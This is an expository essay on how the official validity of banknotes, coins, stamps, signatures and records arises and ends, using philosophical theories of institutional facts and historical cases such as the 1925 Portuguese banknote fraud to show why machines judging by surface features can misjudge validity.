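# How machines can tell whether money, stamps, signatures and documents are officially valid

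## How an object gains and loses official status

Official validity is the standing that an authority gives to an object or document. A ten-euro note is money, a stamp pays for a letter, a driving licence lets its holder drive and a court order binds the people it names because an issuer with the power to do so gave them that status. The issuer may be a central bank, a post office, a licensing agency or a court. Paper and ink matter less than one might expect. Two banknotes can look the same under a magnifying glass when only one of them is money, and a stamp with an obvious printing error can still be valid postage.

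Machines now do much of the checking. Vending machines test coins and notes, postal sorters scan stamps, banks compare signatures on cheques, and software examines photographs of passports, invoices and diplomas. These machines mostly detect surface features, which are properties a device can measure on the object itself, such as its size, colours, wording and how its ink reflects infrared light. The object's status (its official standing as valid, void, expired or revoked) depends partly on events elsewhere, such as a decision in a ministry or a vote by a bank's board. Much of the vocabulary philosophers use for facts of this sort goes back to a four-page paper about buying potatoes.

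### Brute facts and institutional facts

In *On Brute Facts*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1958) asked what it takes for her to owe her grocer money. She ordered potatoes, and he delivered them and sent a bill. She argued that her debt consists in nothing more than these events, but that they amount to a debt only given the institutions of buying and selling. The statement that she owes the money does not describe those institutions, just as the statement that she gave someone a shilling does not describe the British currency.

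The same events could have happened without creating a debt. In Anscombe's example, the order, the delivery and the bill could all be part of an amateur film. She could even eat the potatoes afterwards, because the grocer doesn't care, and still owe nothing. So events that ordinarily amount to a sale do not prove that a sale took place. One cannot list all the exceptions in advance, since for any special context one can imagine a further context that changes its meaning. (Losing all her goods and going to prison is not an exception, she adds, because she would still owe the money.) One can only say that such events create a debt "in normal circumstances" and give a few examples of circumstances that are not normal. People rarely look for the exceptions and rarely need to, which leaves room for deception.

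For Anscombe, a fact is brute only relative to some other fact. Leaving potatoes at a house is brute relative to supplying them, supplying them is brute relative to the customer's debt, and the debt is brute relative to the customer's being solvent. The American philosopher John Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, instead made a fixed distinction between brute and institutional facts. A brute fact holds without any human institution, as do the facts that Mount Everest has snow near the summit and that a hydrogen atom has one electron. An institutional fact can hold only if an institution exists, and Searle's standing example is that the piece of paper in his pocket is a five-dollar bill. His distinction is more useful for banknotes and licences because it separates brute facts about the paper, such as its weight, from the institutional fact that it is a ten-euro note.

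Searle argues that institutional facts are not matters of opinion, even though they rest on human agreement. He contrasts the judgement that Rembrandt was a better artist than Rubens, which depends on the attitudes of whoever makes it, with the judgement that Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam in 1632, which does not. "This is a five-dollar bill" is a judgement of the second kind. A person can be sincerely and completely wrong about it, and a machine can be wrong too, so it makes sense to ask either to judge it correctly.

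Searle's account of how an institution makes such facts begins with two kinds of rules. A regulative rule governs something people could do without it, as the rule to keep to the right governs driving. A constitutive rule creates what it governs, as the rules of chess create checkmate. Constitutive rules typically have the form "X counts as Y in context C". In Searle's example for money, X is any bill that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing has issued, Y is money, and C is the United States. Strictly, the Bureau prints the notes and the Federal Reserve issues them, which is an important difference.

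Searle distinguishes rules from conventions. In chess, it is a rule that checkmate wins the game, but only a convention that the king is larger than a pawn. A newcomer who identified the king by its height would be right at nearly every board, but wrong at one where a bottle cap stood in for a lost king. Similarly, a banknote's design does not make it money, although the design is an excellent clue that it is, and issuers spend a lot of money to keep that clue reliable.

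He also points out that one cannot replace the descriptions in a constitutive rule with others that happen to pick out the same things. Even if money is the root of all evil, it doesn't follow that the Bureau's bills count as the root of all evil in the United States. The same caution applies to the X in the formula. If every bill the Bureau ever produced had a certain portrait and a certain green, and nothing else in the world did, it still would not follow that whatever has that portrait and that green counts as money. A good forger could later make a bill that had both but had not come from the Bureau.

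### One rule, many notes

In *Social Entities*, the philosopher Amie Thomasson distinguishes rules that give a status to one particular thing from rules that give it to everything meeting a condition. People may accept that a particular river is the border between two countries. With money, they accept a general rule that any piece of paper meeting certain conditions, including who issued it, is a twenty-dollar bill, so nobody has to approve each note separately. The rule covers a type, and each note is a token of that type whose own status follows from the rule and the facts about that note.

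Brian Epstein (2013), in *Social Objects Without Intentions*, uses the example of a single bill, which he names after its serial number, B23846598B. On Searle's rule, that bill is a dollar because it is a bill that the Bureau issued. Epstein considers Thomasson's rules for single objects redundant, since a general rule can always include a condition that only one object meets. But he agrees with her that Searle's wording leaves it unclear whether people accept something about each dollar or about dollars in general. The difference matters to anyone who has to judge notes one at a time, because a person can know the general rule without knowing whether a particular note satisfies it.

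A token can therefore have a status that nobody knows about. In Thomasson's example, a people accept that whoever pulls the sword out of the stone is their king. A foreigner passing by pulls it out and walks on, so they now have a rightful king without knowing it. This could not happen with the river, because that river is the border only if people accept that it is.

Forgers rely on the opposite error, in which people accept something as official when it is not. Smith and Searle (2003) argue over several examples in *The Construction of Social Reality*, an exchange named after Searle's book. Barry Smith imagines a forger who floods Albania with fake dollar bills. Albanians accept the bills, so they count as dollars there, but they are not dollars, as would become clear as soon as someone presented them at an American bank. He also imagines a man who murders a house owner, hides her body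 and doctors the registration documents. Everybody believes the man owns the house, but he does not. Smith offered these examples as objections to the phrase "counts as", and philosophers still disagree about what makes a status real. Both men can accept that general belief in a token's status does not settle what that status is.

Thomasson describes Searle's view that a log's physical features can let it serve as a bench, but physical features alone cannot make a river serve as a border or paper serve as money. Epstein argues that issuing a note involves people's intentions. Presumably nobody forms an intention about each bill, but someone authorises the printing and someone starts the press, and without some such act it is hard to see how the Bureau would have issued anything.

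Some money needs no issuer. Epstein's example is the cowrie shell, one of the most widely used currencies in history. Its users neither made the shells nor marked them. Once the rule was in place, any shell of the snail *Cypraea moneta* was money, so a nineteenth-century West African treasure hunter could correctly have mapped the money lying uncollected on the sea floor. A machine would only have needed to recognise the species. Banknotes are harder because the rule for modern money requires an act of an issuer, not because they are institutional objects.

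Laws and court rulings are not physical objects. Thomasson observes that when Congress passes a bill and the president signs it, a new law comes into existence that is distinct from the signed sheet and can survive its destruction. A judgment is likewise distinct from the paper it is printed on, so a smudged photocopy may accurately reproduce a binding ruling, and a crisp page with a seal may contain a ruling that no judge gave.

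### A working formula for validity

These pieces fit into a formula that is rough but good enough to sort the cases. Let x be an object, i an issuer, and s and t times:

An object is valid at a given time if and only if the specified issuer issued it at or before that time, the issuer had authority when issuing it to issue objects of that type, and between issue and the given time the object did not expire and nobody with the power to revoke it did so.

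In symbols:

> Valid(x, t) ⇔ there are i and s ≤ t such that Issued(i, x, s) ∧ Authority(i, x, s) ∧ ¬Ended(x, s, t)

Issuing an object is usually a separate act from making it. A central bank issues a note when it pays the note out, and until then the finished note is not yet money. A registrar issues a certificate by signing it and handing it over.

*Authority* is assessed at time s, when the object is issued, not at time t, when someone checks it. A marriage certificate therefore remains valid after the registrar retires, and a degree remains valid after the university closes. Authority is itself an institutional fact, and it usually depends on others. The Bank of Portugal could issue notes because a law of 1887 gave it the exclusive right, and parliament could pass that law because a constitution gave it the power to do so. Legal systems sometimes relax the requirement. Under the common-law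 de facto officer doctrine, courts may uphold the acts of an apparent official whose appointment later proves defective. The institution's own rules then supply the authority that seemed to be missing, so the formula still holds, but a checker has to know about the doctrine.

*Ended* covers revocation and expiry. An agency can revoke one token, such as one person's driver's licence, or a government can revoke a whole type at once. Expiry needs no further act, as when a passport passes its expiry date.

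The formula still needs Searle's context C, because an object can be valid for one purpose or in one place and not in another. Anscombe's warning about normal circumstances also applies to every word of the formula, because no finite list covers all the ways in which something that looks like an act of issue might fail to be one. The formula therefore works as a default, to which new legal arguments and new frauds keep adding exceptions.

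The formula doesn't mention how x looks. Appearance sometimes affects status directly, because an institution's rules require a certain form, such as two witnesses' signatures on a will. Otherwise it matters only as evidence of status, and it is evidence mainly because issuers try to make it impossible for anyone else to reproduce.

### The Portuguese banknotes of 1925

In Portugal, a swindler got around that careful work by going to the people who did it. The economic historian Henry Wigan (2004) describes the fraud in *The Effects of the 1925 Portuguese Bank Note Crisis*. Artur Alves Reis conceived the plan in 1924 while in an Oporto jail for embezzlement and illicit arms dealing. Reading about the Bank of Portugal, he learned that it sometimes had notes printed in secret and had no department for catching duplicate note numbers. After leaving jail, he posed as the Bank's agent for a confidential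 loan to the colony of Angola and forged the contracts for it.

His accomplices took the papers to Waterlow and Sons, a London security printer that already held the Bank's printing plates and a contract to use them. Waterlow took some care and asked the Bank's governor for specific authorisation. But the request went through one of the accomplices, who passed it to Reis, and Reis wrote the governor's reply. The firm then used the Bank's own plates to print 500-escudo notes of the Vasco da Gama design. Casemine's *Waterlow & Sons Ltd v. Banco de Portugal*, a summary of the lawsuit that followed, puts the number of unauthorised notes at 580,000. Estimates of how many reached the public range from Wigan's 200,000 to the 209,718 in *A Colossal Fraud*, by a writer for the Melbourne *Age*. Wigan estimates that the 200,000 notes were worth 0.88 percent of Portugal's national product for the year.

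A suspicious bank manager once sent one of the notes to the Bank of Portugal for an opinion, and the Bank replied that it was perfectly good. It is hard to see how examining the note alone could have led to any other answer.

The fraud failed for other reasons. In November 1925 the Lisbon newspaper *O Século* began asking how Reis's new bank could make enormous loans without needing deposits, and the publicity led to an official investigation. Lynne Booker, of the Algarve History Association, reports that a bank cashier had noticed by chance in October that he had two identical Vasco da Gama notes, both apparently genuine. On 4 December an inspector going through deposits from Reis's bank found more notes with matching numbers.

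A serial number is as easy to photograph as the portrait, but one note alone can't show that its number has been duplicated. Each of the cashier's two notes was flawless by itself, and he found the fault only by comparing them. He could then tell that at least one was bad, but not which. The Bank's board met on 6 December, found it almost impossible to separate good notes from bad ones, and decided to call in every 500-escudo note. The Bank exchanged them all, including Reis's, until 26 December.

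Reis's notes are a clear example of misissue, because they were made with official equipment and through official channels but without authority. Under the same formula, the Bank's reply to the worried manager was a mistaken report about the note, not an act of issue. The December exchange also did not show that Reis's notes had been valid all along, since the Bank honoured them to avert a monetary crisis and then sued the printer for the cost.

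That lawsuit reached the House of Lords in 1932, and its outcome depended on what a banknote is. Portugal's notes were not convertible into gold, so Waterlow argued that the Bank had lost only paper and printing when it exchanged good notes for bad ones. Two of the five judges agreed and would have awarded £8,922. The majority held that the Bank parts with purchasing power equal to a note's face value when it issues the note, and they awarded £610,392 after deducting what the Bank had recovered from the conspirators. The Bank also claimed that notes still in its vault had this value, but it lost on that point, so a note gains its face value only when it is issued. Waterlow also argued that at some date between 9 and 16 December the Bank had become able to tell the two sets of notes apart and should have stopped paying. "Indistinguishable" may therefore mean that examiners could not tell the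 notes apart when the scandal broke, and perhaps not that the notes were physically identical.

Meanwhile, Reis had been buying shares in the Bank of Portugal, the only institution that could start proceedings against forgers of its notes. He needed 45,000 voting shares for control and had 10,000 by early November. Had he succeeded, the Bank might have kept quiet, leaving the notes invalid but much safer to spend. Or it might have formally adopted them, which under the formula would have been a late act of issue and made the notes valid without changing them physically. The United States government has done this with a coin.

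### A coin, a stamp and two banknotes

In 1933 the Mint in Philadelphia struck 445,500 double eagles, gold coins with a face value of twenty dollars. President Franklin Roosevelt had meanwhile taken the country off gold coinage, and the Mint never issued them. It gave two to the Smithsonian Institution and melted nearly all the rest. A small number got out, apparently through a local jeweller, and one of them probably went to King Farouk of Egypt. The Mint had made these coins with the correct metal and dies, but for decades the government treated them as stolen property that had never become money.

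In 1996 federal agents seized the coin believed to be Farouk's from a British dealer in New York. After years of litigation, the two sides agreed to auction it and split the proceeds. It sold in July 2002 for about 7.6 million dollars, and the buyer paid another twenty dollars, its face value, so that the Treasury could issue the coin and make it legal money without changing the metal. Two years later the jeweller's family sent the Mint ten more 1933 double eagles for authentication. The Mint's experts found them genuine, and the Mint kept them. A jury sided with the government in 2011, as did a federal appeals court in 2016. Physical examination could not show why the auctioned coin is lawful money in private hands while the other ten, from the same striking, are not.

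A misprinted stamp can still be valid postage. In May 1918 the United States introduced a 24-cent airmail stamp showing a Curtiss JN-4 biplane, the "Jenny", in blue inside a red frame. The two colours were printed in separate passes, and on at least one sheet the aeroplane came out upside down. William Robey, a stamp collector, bought that sheet of a hundred at a Washington post office for its face value of 24 dollars. Postal inspectors tried to get it back, but he refused and sold it within days for 15,000 dollars. The stamps were valid despite the obvious error because the post office had the authority to sell postage and had sold them as postage. If someone at the printing works had noticed the error first, the sheet would have been destroyed as waste, and the same hundred pieces of paper would never have legally become stamps.

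On the evening of 8 November 2016, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced on television that India's existing 500 and 1,000 rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. They made up about 86 percent of the value of the country's cash. The notes lost this status without changing physically, so perfect examinations of a note at 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. would have produced identical readings, even though it was legal tender only at the first.

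For some days afterwards, petrol stations, railway counters and government hospitals could still take the old notes, so the same note could buy diesel but not vegetables. Holders could deposit the notes in banks until the end of December, because losing legal tender status did not yet cancel the central bank's obligation to honour them. A 2017 law cancelled that obligation and limited how many of the notes a person could keep. The notes therefore lost their official status in stages, and for several weeks whether a note was valid depended on what it was being used for.

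### Signatures

A signer acts as the issuer of their own signature. Courts generally ask whether a person made or authorised a mark with the intention of signing, and the shape of the mark usually matters only as evidence of this. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind most American commercial law, almost any symbol, including an X or a rubber stamp, counts as a signature if a person makes or adopts it with the intent to authenticate a document.

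A signature can also be valid when a machine writes it. An autopen holds a real pen and moves it along the path of a stored signature. In 2005 lawyers at the US Justice Department advised that a president may sign a bill by directing a subordinate to affix his signature, for instance with an autopen. In 2011, while in France, Barack Obama had an extension of the Patriot Act signed this way. When Joe Biden's autopen pardons came under attack in 2025, the serious charge was that aides had run the machine without a decision from him. Biden answered that he had made every decision, a claim that nobody could prove or disprove by examining the ink.

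A forged signature, even one that matches the original down to the pressure of the strokes, doesn't ordinarily bind the person it names, because that person neither made it nor authorised it, as they would have with an autopen. There are exceptions, as Anscombe would expect. The victim may ratify the forged signature, or may have been so negligent about it that a court holds them to the document.

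### The specification problem

A classifier is a program that assigns an object one of a fixed set of labels based on measurements of it, usually after being fitted to many labelled examples. An agent is a program that chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal, such as paying a supplier's invoices. The builder of either has to supply a specification, a statement of what the system is meant to detect or achieve. This may be the labels on the training examples, a reward for good results, code, or an instruction in plain words. The specification problem is that the labels, rewards and instructions are about validity, while the input consists mostly of surface features.

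Part of the difficulty is a lack of evidence. If a scanner picks up no difference between one of Reis's notes and the authorised note with the same number, a classifier will give both the same answer and be wrong about one of them (or, if it has some randomness in it, give both the same odds). More training cannot help, because the difference is not in the input. A better scanner might help, if Waterlow was right that the two sets of notes could be told apart. Otherwise the system needs information from outside the object, such as an entry in the issuer's register or a digital signature that it can check.

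The other problem lies in the training examples, and it is harder to notice because it can spoil a system whose evidence is adequate. People supply the labels, and they too judge mostly by appearance. If someone had assembled a training set in Lisbon in the summer of 1925 and asked the Bank of Portugal to label it, the bank would have labelled Reis's notes genuine, and the classifier would have learned to treat Waterlow's printing as validity. Even correct labels can leave it unclear which property a classifier should learn. Before November 2016, "matches the Reserve Bank of India's design" and "is legal tender" agreed on nearly every high-value rupee note that a machine was likely to meet, apart from skilled counterfeits. A classifier could score almost perfectly by learning either property, and its training examples did not show which one its makers intended. At midnight on 8 November the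 notes stopped being legal tender, but a machine that had learned the design went on accepting them.

A reward has the same weakness. If an agent is rewarded whenever a payment goes through or a clerk accepts a document, the reward tracks acceptance rather than validity, and Smith's fake dollars were accepted all over Albania. An instruction in words, such as "pay only valid invoices", is better because it names the right goal. An agent that understands the instruction may know that validity depends on who issued an invoice and whether anyone has cancelled it since, but it is still looking only at a PDF. The manager who sent his banknote to Lisbon had the same problem. He knew what he wanted to find out and asked the right institution, but it examined only the note.

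## What makes the status real: rival theories

Under the working formula for validity, a note's status depends on whether someone with authority issued it, however people treat it afterwards. Some philosophers agree. Others hold that the status depends on records or on the reasons people have for accepting the note, and on some of their theories a good enough forgery is money. The disagreement matters to anyone building a checking machine, because each theory implies that the machine should track something different.

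Two imaginary fifty-euro notes help to separate the theories. The first, the lucky forgery, is a forger's print so good that nobody ever detects it. People spend it for twenty years, until a central bank shreds it as worn out and issues a fresh note in its place. The second, the washed note, is one that the central bank properly issued, but a hot wash left it looking wrong, and every shopkeeper, bank clerk and machine that sees it takes it for a fake.

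### Accepting a rule and accepting a note

Searle argues that paper can serve as money only if people collectively accept that it has a certain status, because its physical features alone aren't enough. He compares this to a tribe's boundary wall that crumbles to a line of stones. The stones can't physically stop anyone, but neighbours who recognise them as the boundary still keep out. The status carries rights and obligations, which Searle calls deontic powers.

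Collective acceptance, in Searle's sense, is something people do together, not just a view that many of them happen to share. Emma Tieffenbach (2010), in *Searle and Menger on Money*, illustrates the difference with two people who each happen to use a log as a bench, and two dancers who use it that way as part of a choreography. Only the dancers are acting together, and accepting a currency is supposed to be more like what they do.

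Everyone accepts the lucky forgery, so Searle's theory seems to make it money. Smith raised this objection using the fake dollars in Albania. Searle replied that people have "preferred criteria" for counting things as dollars, and that these criteria should prevail over how people treat a particular piece of paper. So people collectively accept a rule for what counts as a dollar. If that rule requires issue by the central bank, Searle must say that the lucky forgery was never money and that the washed note still is.

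Louis Larue (2022), in *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics*, thinks that Searle's theory can count counterfeit money as an institution too, since it describes institutions without judging them. This is hard to reconcile with the preferred criteria. The shopkeepers who took the forgery mistakenly believed that the central bank had issued the note, so they weren't adopting a new currency.

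A system built on Searle's theory would therefore need to identify the criteria and determine whether a given note meets them. It could get the criteria from statutes or by asking people what makes a note genuine. Asking them whether a particular note is genuine would mostly reveal how the note looks to them.

Jan Almäng's *Legal Facts and Dependence on Representations* (2016) argues that Searle ties status too closely to power. It separates an object's status from its function, meaning the powers or role the object has in practice. A status usually rests on a general description of the form "An object which is a K is an S in C", for instance that any note the central bank has issued is money in the euro area. This description can fit a note that nobody has an opinion about, but a function depends on how people regard the particular object in front of them. Under a further rule, objects with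 the status ought to have the function.

On this theory, the lucky forgery functions as money without having the status of money. The washed note has that status even though it doesn't function as money. Almäng finds the same gap in taxation, where an office that miscalculates may collect more or less than the law requires. His distinction explains how people could buy groceries with the forgery for so long even though it was never money. It also reveals an ambiguity in training data, because a person who labels a note "valid" may be reporting its status or predicting how people will treat it.

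### Money that nobody can hold up to the light

Smith's next objection concerns money without paper. In "X counts as Y in context C", a banknote supplies a physical object for X, but a bank balance doesn't seem to. Searle had suggested in his book that a blip on a computer disk would do. Smith argued that nobody can buy anything with the blip, which only records the money, as an IOU records a debt, and that a debt can exist without any paper. Smith and Searle call these cases "free-standing Y terms", because the status isn't attached to a physical object. They aren't rare. Smit, Buekens and du Plessis (2011), in *What is Money?*, report that notes and coins made up only 10.2 percent of the broader American money stock in March 2010.

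Searle conceded that computer traces and credit cards only represent money. He didn't think this damaged his theory, because a status can outlast whatever created it. The obligation created by a promise continues after the words are spoken, and a corporation may never have a physical form. Larue thinks Searle conceded too much. If a bank loses one copy of its records, no money disappears, but if every bank lost every copy, the balances would be gone, as many people's bitcoins were when the MtGox exchange crashed.

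Frank Hindriks (2024), in *The Social Ontology of Money*, finds Searle's concession mysterious. In Searle's theory, people impose statuses on things, so it is unclear how a status imposed on nothing could have any effects. Hindriks proposes that money is sometimes an object and sometimes a property of a person, namely purchasing power. He imagines someone who decides to become a hermit and throws all his cash into the air on the town square for whoever catches it. For a moment the notes belong to nobody, but they are still money. Electronic money can't be ownerless in this way, because it always belongs to a particular holder.

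If Hindriks is right, checking a bank statement is a different kind of task from checking a banknote. A printed statement could be genuine and unaltered even if the money left the account an hour ago. The system has to find out what the account holder can pay now, which it can't learn from the printout.

The Italian philosopher Maurizio Ferraris, in *Documentality*, gives records a much larger role. His law, "Object = Inscribed Act", says that a social object is an act involving at least two people that leaves an inscription on paper, in a computer file or in people's minds. On this view, if nobody wrote down a wedding and everybody forgot it, there would be no marriage. The theory can also account for debts and bank balances, since both can consist of recorded acts. Ferraris and Torrengo (2014), in a paper also called *Documentality*, argue that social reality is grounded in records of social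 acts and that the content of collective intentions is not so important. Ferraris has also argued that constitutive rules themselves depend on recordings and documents.

Ferraris can deny that the lucky forgery is money, because the central bank never performed the act that the words and numbers on it appear to record. The washed note does record such an act, however odd it looks, so he can call it money.

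A falsified register is harder for Ferraris to explain. In Smith's example, a murderer doctors the registration of his victim's house, so the record supports his claim to it. Smith also cites the East German administration, which between 1945 and 1949 painted old titles in the land registers black or removed the pages, then wrote in new titles. If the record makes someone the owner, painting over it would end their ownership. Ferraris could answer that a false entry records no genuine transfer. But then the entry's standing depends on an event outside the register, which a system that searches only the register cannot check.

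Ownership also seems to be able to survive without any record. Smith imagines a valuable Dutch painting found in the Lucca family's cellar in Genoa. After ten years, investigators have learned only that its accredited owner met the family's representatives in Amsterdam about a century ago, and that nobody else has a claim. They award the painting to the family. Smith argues that if the Luccas are the rightful owners now, they were also the rightful owners during the ninety years when no document recorded it. Richard Davies (2014), in *What Documents Cannot Do*, concludes that documents don't create social objects and at most corroborate some social facts.

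The answer may differ between institutions. Under Australia's Torrens system of land title, registration generally confers ownership, so even a forged transfer can give good title to an innocent buyer who registers it. Ferraris's equation is nearly true there because the law has made it so. Where it hasn't, Davies's view seems closer to the truth, and a machine should treat the register as strong evidence, though it may have been falsified.

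### Whatever works as money

Hindriks and the philosopher Francesco Guala start from what institutions do for people. They hold that institutions are rules in equilibrium, meaning that each person has reason to follow the rules as long as the others do. Larue illustrates the idea with two tribes that can't hunt on the same ground at the same time. They can solve this problem with the rule that whoever arrives first hunts first, and neither tribe gains by breaking the rule while the other keeps it.

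A seller faces a similar problem with a banknote. Suppose the goods she would hand over are worth c to her, the note would buy her goods worth v, and p is the chance that the next seller will take it. If a refused note is worthless to her, accepting it pays on average when

> p × v > c, or equivalently p > c / v

If a seller's goods are worth 40 euros to her, she gains by taking a 50-euro note for them only if p, the chance that the next seller will accept the note, is above 80 percent. When nearly everyone takes notes that look right, p is close to 1 and her best policy is to take them too, and when nearly everyone refuses them, her best policy is to refuse, so either pattern sustains itself. The lucky forgery has the same p as a genuine note because the next seller can't tell them apart. The washed note has a p of zero.

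Guala and Hindriks developed this theory together, but they could disagree about whether the lucky forgery is money. Hindriks reports that, for Guala, a thing's status as money ultimately depends on whether it performs the functions of money, so a currency ruined by hyperinflation is no longer money, even if it is still official. If Guala applied that test to single notes, he would have to count the lucky forgery as money but not the washed note. He could reply that the test is for whole currencies. Hindriks can exclude the forgery more easily because he distinguishes a base rule, which sets the conditions for being an instance of a particular currency, from a status rule, which gives the powers of money in general. A forgery fails a base rule that requires notes to be issued by the central bank, however well it circulates.

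Larue doubts that something counts as money because of how well it performs money's functions. No currency performs all of them well for everyone all the time, and nobody has a good account of how well it must do so, or for how many people. According to Larue, Searle objects that equilibria are too common to explain institutions. Rowers who settle into a shared pace, for example, have coordinated without creating an institution.

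Two of Guala's critics object that outward performance leaves out people's reasons. They describe three communities that pass gold around in exactly the same way. In the first, people take it because they can trade it on, and in the second, they want it for jewellery, fountain pen nibs and teeth. In the third, they think it is a lucky gift from the gods, and that politeness requires giving something valuable in return. The critics argue that only the first community has money, because a transaction is monetary only if people take the thing for its exchange value. A system with only a log of who gave what to whom couldn't tell the three communities apart. But the condition is necessary, not sufficient, so it doesn't settle the case of the forgery, which people did take for its exchange value.

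Smit and colleagues think that incentives can replace Searle's apparatus altogether. They replace "X counts as Y in C" with "S is incentivised to act in manner Z towards X". On this view, a traffic light is something people have reason to stop at when it is red. If Alex and Bob are alone on an island and each threatens to beat up the other for crossing a line, the line is a border, even though they have agreed on nothing. Money works the same way. Alex could hand out pieces of paper called Lex and announce that anyone who fails to give him 50 of them at the end of the year will get a lash with a cane. Everyone would then have a reason to acquire Lex, so people would sell things for them, and the practice might continue after Alex died.

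On this account, the source and legitimacy of the incentive don't matter. Smit and colleagues are therefore the most likely of these philosophers to call the lucky forgery money, because everyone who was offered it had the same reason to accept it as to accept any other fifty. They also regard banknotes as only records of the holder's ability to acquire goods. Their evidence is that governments replace damaged notes, so destroying the paper need not destroy the money. The holder of the lucky forgery could acquire goods with it, and the central bank replaced the note when it wore out.

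They could resist this conclusion by citing the laws against passing counterfeits, which would give anyone who knew about the forgery a reason to refuse it. But nobody knew, so they would have to count the reasons people would have had with better information. The washed note raises the same difficulty in reverse. No shopkeeper has a reason to accept it, yet its holder might have a reason to keep it and try to prove where it came from.

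An account based only on incentives seems to miss the difference between being able to spend something and having a right to spend it. Tieffenbach makes a similar criticism of the Austrian economist Carl Menger, who explained money as the unplanned result of barterers each pursuing their own advantage. She argues that his story shows how money could arise without any collective acceptance, but that self-interest can't explain the rights and obligations money brings. Someone who unknowingly spends a forgery gets the groceries without having had a right to pay with it, and a system that tracked only incentives would not detect that the right was missing.

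Uskali Mäki (2021), in *Reflections on the Ontology of Money*, defines money as a bundle of causal powers, such as the powers to pay for things and to store value, that is sustained by institutions. These institutions include banks, property rights, contracts and the state. Money in general has these powers only as long as people exercise them, but a particular note can keep its powers unused, just as a landmine that never goes off keeps the power to explode. Mäki complains that Searle's formula specifies which things are money but not what money is.

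Mäki's theory fits the washed note well, because a note that can keep its powers unused need not lose them when people refuse it. The lucky forgery is harder for the theory to explain, since people reliably bought things with it for twenty years, and one could fairly call that a causal power. Mäki can answer that the institutions sustain the powers of issued notes, and that the forgery worked only because people mistook it for an issued note. On that answer, a system would have to track whether the institutions support a note as well as what happens when somebody spends it.

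Mäki also compares how people recognise gold with how they recognise money. The features they use for gold, such as its colour and malleability, have a stable connection with its atomic structure, while those they use for money vary by country and period. A classifier that has learned the look of gold will therefore not need to relearn it next century, but one that has learned the look of a fifty-euro note will need retraining when the note is redesigned.

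### Whether everyone can be wrong

Most of these verdicts assume that a whole society can be mistaken about a note. The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, whose argument Mäki discusses, agreed. He wrote that a dollar bill can be counterfeit "even though forever undetected as such", because its status depends on where and in what circumstances somebody made it. But he thought a society could not be wrong about whether money exists at all, because if everyone believes that there is such a thing as money, and behaves accordingly, then there is.

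Mäki isn't sure the line is so clear. Ruben supports the general claim by describing people who hand over particular tokens as if they were money, and it is hard to say how this differs from everyone being wrong about those tokens. Perhaps the difference is between being wrong about some tokens and being wrong about all of them. One forgery can go unnoticed among millions of genuine notes because there are genuine notes to mistake it for. If every note in circulation turned out to have been printed by a forger, it would be much less obvious that the society had no money.

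Almäng's general descriptions explain how people can be wrong about a single object, since whether a note fits a description may depend on an event that everyone has forgotten. Some statuses do not rest on such a description. In Almäng's view, Augusto Pinochet became president of Chile in 1974 because people widely accepted his claim, not because he met any condition in a legal code. In a case like that, there is no separate rule that could show everyone to be wrong. Where a status does rest on a description, the description may also require somebody to recognise particular people, as when an official has to recognise a couple as marrying.

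Sometimes nobody can find out what the status is. Smith recounts that after German reunification, one house could have three claimants: a buyer who got it from the East German government, a refugee who had bought it from the Nazi government in the 1930s, and the descendants of Jewish owners who had fled. An office on the island of Rügen reported up to twelve claims to the same property. Searle answered that judges and lawyers, and perhaps in the end armies, must settle such disputes, and that his theory only describes what they are about. Almäng adds that there may be a correct answer even if no court can discover it. That seems right when the evidence is lost but the law is clear. But if no rule establishes which kind of claim prevails, there may be no answer until someone with authority gives one. A classifier that must answer "valid" or "void" cannot report either situation.

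### Four targets for a specification

The dispute leaves four candidates for what a system should track: whether people accept an item, whether it meets the rules, whether it is recorded as valid, and whether someone will actually honour it. All four give the same result for an ordinary banknote in a shop.

| Case | What people accept | What the rules say | What the record says | What will be honoured |
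|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary genuine note | Money | Money | Issued | Yes |
| Lucky forgery | Money | Not money | Issued, if the forger copied a real number | Yes |
| Washed note | Fake | Money | Issued | No, unless its holder can prove its origin |
| House with a doctored register | The murderer's | The victim's heirs' | The murderer's | The murderer's claim, until evidence turns up |

As with the rupee notes, ordinary examples can't show which target a machine has learned. Its makers have to decide the right answers for cases like those in the lower rows, then test the machine on them.

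Which theory a machine should follow depends on who will use it. A shopkeeper mainly wants to know whether her bank will credit the note, so she loses no money if her till accepts a forgery that the bank also accepts. A central bank estimating how many counterfeits are in circulation would count the same result as a false acceptance. For the murdered woman's heirs, a system that reports the register's contents is worse than useless, because it presents the murderer's lie as an official finding.

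Designers can build a machine to test for "what will be honoured" only if they specify who will honour it and until when. The Bank of Portugal exchanged Reis's notes until 26 December 1925, although it had never authorised them, so the correct result for those notes changed after that date.

The acceptance target has its own weakness, because shops and banks increasingly leave the decision to machines, whose decisions then become part of what counts as acceptance. If every till and bank in a country ran the same software, and people took whatever it passed, the software would be right about acceptance no matter what it let through, though it could still be wrong about who had issued the notes.

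## The limits of judging by appearance

Suppose a designer wants a machine to follow the rules, so it should reject the lucky forgery and accept the washed note. How well it can do this from a scan alone is partly a mathematical question. Let Y be an object's status, X its surface features as the machine's sensors record them, and H its provenance, meaning who made it, on whose authority, and what has happened to it since. The machine must infer Y from X alone. For simplicity, we call every valid object genuine and every other object, including a misissue, fake.

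### The best possible accuracy

Suppose that half of the objects are genuine and half are fake. Write g(x) for the share of genuine objects that produce the reading x, and f(x) for the share of fakes that produce it. Objects with the same reading look identical to the classifier, so its best policy is to give them all the same answer, choosing whichever kind produces that reading more often. Adding up the objects it gets right over all readings gives

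> best accuracy = ½ Σ max(g(x), f(x))

The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half the gap between them, and g and f each add up to 1 over all readings. So

> best accuracy = ½ + ½ TV, where TV = ½ Σ |g(x) − f(x)|

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 when each reading is as likely to come from a fake as from a genuine object, and 1 when no reading can come from both. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) derives the same limit, a minimum error of ½(1 − TV), for software that tries to tell AI-written essays from human ones. Such software could be perfect only if AI and humans could never produce the same text.

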